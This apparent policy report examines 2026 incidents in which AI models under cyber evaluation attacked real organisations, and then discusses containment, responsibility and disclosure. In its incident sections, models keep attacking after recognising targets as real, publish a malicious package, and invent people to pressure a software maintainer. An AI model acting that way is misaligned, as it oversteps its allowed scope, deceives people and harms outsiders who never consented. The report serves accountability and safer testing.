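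Readers in 2025 therefore had to trust METR about some of the facts, but they could examine the reasoning. Someone who thought Anthropic had overlooked a way for a model to cause harm could say so without seeing any confidential data. In 2026, a reader who doubts that AI caused 80% of the acceleration can't identify the step where METR might have gone wrong, because most of the steps are missing.

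Anthropic probably found it easier to be open in 2025 because explaining why a model is unlikely to sabotage its developer gives rivals little help in building a better one. Explaining why research has sped up might help them a great deal, so the company can't publish its full argument on this question without also disclosing information it wants to keep secret.

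## When safety tests harmed outsiders

A safety test can harm people who have no connection with the developer or the evaluator. Between April and July 2026, AI models under test attacked real organisations that had not agreed to take part, while trying to solve exercises about fictional ones. AEF-1 and the other codes deal mainly with what evaluators need from developers and owe to their readers, so evaluators had little written guidance on their duty to anyone else.

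### The break-ins during Irregular's tests

Irregular, a security company based in Tel Aviv, tests models' hacking abilities for several leading developers. In its capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to retrieve hidden information from a simulated network. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company runs thousands of simulations before a model's release and typically has 48 to 72 hours to run them.

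Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what went wrong in some of these tests. Anthropic had removed the filters it puts on released models so that the tests would show the models' full ability. It also told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet.

In one exercise, the imaginary company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, attacked the real company instead, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. In a third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one.

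The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued despite them. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then wrongly decided it was still in a simulation. The research model stopped once it concluded that it had broken into a real system. Anthropic warns against reading much into a comparison of three isolated incidents.

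Other developers had similar incidents. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular told it on 29 July that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. OpenAI describes this as separate from its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had broken into another organisation. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed source who said the model also changed the organisation's internal systems. Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Google says the model stopped each time it identified the company as real (The Irish Times, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*, 2026).

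The sum of the developers' figures is probably too high, because Irregular says different customers' models attacked the same real domain. Irregular also traces the disclosures to "a single evaluation scenario", whereas Anthropic says each of its incidents involved a different scenario. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular's account didn't include a total number of incidents.

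Some of these break-ins went unnoticed for months. The earliest of Anthropic's three dated from April, but the company did not start looking until 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It found all three within a day, so the evidence was already in its records.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic eventually searched. If it had reviewed a random 5% of them (an invented figure), the chance of including at least one of the six would have been

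1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

The reviewer would then have had to recognise a real break-in among thousands of simulated ones. Even the full search may not have produced a final count of incidents. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since disclosed a fourth.

### An open connection by design

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave the models it was testing internet access. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise in late July, with seven models. The institute wanted to see what a capable attacker could do with the models, so it also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

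In 10 of the runs, models took 19 actions outside the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on alert people rather than technical barriers.

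The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and contained the incident within about an hour. The team relied on general security monitoring because nobody had set up monitoring for the exercise. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible to the model unless it went out of bounds. OpenAI says the prompt named the networks the models could attack and several systems they couldn't, but didn't explain how they could use the internet.

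EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) rightly distinguishes this from a model escaping its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs. The institute's sandbox held, and a stronger one would have made no difference while the models could act on the open internet.

### Whose job was it?

| | Anthropic | Meta | Google | UK institute |
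| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open by mistake | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Time before discovery | About three months for the earliest incident | Unclear | Unclear, though Google heard after two to three months | Three days |
| Who discovered it | Anthropic | Unclear | Irregular told Google | The institute |
| Who told those affected | Anthropic, which had reached two of the three by 30 July | Unclear, though Irregular says it made sure affected parties knew | Google says it made sure all three knew | The institute, partly through the software platform GitHub |
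| How the public learned | Anthropic's own report, 30 July | Press reports and Meta's confirmation, 5 August | A Wall Street Journal report and Google's confirmation, 18 September | The institute's own report, 4 August |

Irregular and its customers each seem to have relied on the other to isolate the tests. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular and says neither company knew about the open connection. Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing each exercise's setup with its customers, which suggests that the old one was not clear enough. Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2026).

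Irregular ran the environment and could most easily have checked the connection. But the developers supplied models without their usual safeguards, which is why an open connection was so dangerous. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) was therefore right to ask Meta in a letter how it authorises reduced safeguards. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by the end of August it also blamed its models' motivated reasoning and recklessness.

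Irregular routinely checked that its fictional company names didn't belong to anyone. The check failed in this case, and Irregular's explanations are hard to reconcile. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that Irregular had variously described the overlap as human oversight, as a domain too obscure to find, and as something that can arise after a test is designed. Irregular's plan to keep rechecking names would solve only the last of these problems.

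The UK institute, by contrast, followed the prevailing norm. It describes open internet access and disabled filters as common practice in frontier evaluations. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Practitioners can all follow a norm and still endanger outsiders if nobody is responsible for updating it.

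Real-time monitoring was barely a norm. Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its security and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but it says this effort missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. An embedded evaluator at Anthropic might have missed the problem too, because the faulty environment belonged to another company.

### What penetration testers do differently

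For decades, organisations have hired security specialists called penetration testers to try to break into their systems. The tester usually gets written permission from the system's owner first. The two sides agree which systems are in scope, which methods the tester may use, and whom to call if something goes wrong. Permission also matters legally, because breaking into someone's computer without it is a crime in many countries.

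AI evaluators had an understandable reason to skip these steps, since nobody needs permission to attack a company that doesn't exist. But a model that can reach the internet can attack real systems whose owners never gave permission, so its evaluator needs the same precautions as any other tester, starting with a clear scope. Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden information.

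A written scope would not have been enough, however. A human tester who finds that a target belongs to a stranger has strong reasons to stop, including the risk of prosecution. Opus 4.7 identified its target as real but kept going. Evaluators therefore need technical limits and someone who can stop the run, as well as clear instructions.

Emergency contacts are also harder for evaluators to arrange than for penetration testers. A penetration tester has the client's phone number, while Anthropic had to track down three organisations that didn't know it had attacked them. The two it reached before publishing hadn't noticed any attack. Evaluators can't arrange contacts in advance with every organisation on the internet, so prevention matters more for them.

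Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that Irregular should have solved its monitoring problems before offering the service. Irregular replies, in effect, that the problem is new because ordinary security tools flag simulated attacks as well as real ones. That is a fair point about monitoring, but checking whether a machine can reach the internet is much simpler.

### Telling the public

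All the parties that described their notifications accepted that the victims should know, but they disagreed about whether to tell the public. Anthropic published three days after it began contacting the affected organisations, and the UK institute published a week after its discovery. Google told the three companies, and a spokesperson said it had notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. But Google saw no need for a public announcement because Gemini had done no damage.

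Google's reason does not account for what other people can learn from an incident. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published, and The Irish Times reports that Irregular told Google about the Gemini break-ins after learning of the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had also kept quiet, the companies that were broken into in April and May might still not know.

Irregular's duty to its customers conflicted with its duty to everyone else. In August it wrote that it had timed its account to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Irregular had told Google about the Gemini incidents in late July, but Google didn't comment publicly until September. Irregular may have meant only the customers who planned to comment, but readers could reasonably have concluded that they knew about every developer involved.

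The UK institute gave the number of runs, the models responsible and the times of detection, but Woodward said outsiders could not test anything in Irregular's account. Like the institute, METR (2026) was fairly open about a smaller incident of its own, in which a researcher's compromised computing instance caused a surge in use of a developer's models. It acknowledged that its dashboard had missed some of the activity and that free access had left it without a natural limit on spending. Neither METR nor the institute had to protect a paying customer's reputation. Evaluators that do have paying customers to protect could add a contract clause letting them report an incident after a fixed number of days.

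### New terms for dangerous tests

Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents and had resumed them by 31 August. It asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it says it also follows itself:

- Run the test in a hardened sandbox without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
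- Have the model try to escape the sandbox beforehand, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the exercise is solvable.
- Tell the model what is in and out of scope.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity in real time, and end the run if it goes out of scope.

Anthropic also wants evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model has no access. A model that is told it has no access and then finds a working connection may treat it as part of the simulation, as Claude did. An instruction applies whether or not the connection is real.

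These practices closely address the known failures, but they could make tests less realistic. Irregular argues that some evaluations need controlled internet access because real attackers have it. Anthropic allows exceptions and works with the evaluator to determine whether they could reliably detect and stop a model that went out of scope. This protects outsiders but gives the developer influence over the test. A developer could refuse internet access for safety reasons and benefit from a lower score. It would be better for a government institute or another evaluator to review disputed cases.

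The UK institute has adopted similar rules. Its staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is introducing real-time monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. These rules could become a shared norm, but Anthropic's terms cover only its testing partners and the institute's rules cover only its own tests. In August, OpenAI promised to bring together government institutes, evaluators and other developers to strengthen common practices for high-risk evaluations. It also said it would review its approach to third-party testing, including when to stop a test and how to report incidents. Irregular promised a white paper on containment but gave no publication date.

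Anthropic and the UK institute both planned to have METR review their incidents independently, and Anthropic offered METR all the transcripts. METR has the expertise to judge why the models behaved as they did, but it also runs its own evaluations and depends on Anthropic for access to models. A penetration-testing firm with no stake in AI evaluation would therefore be a useful second reviewer of the containment failures.
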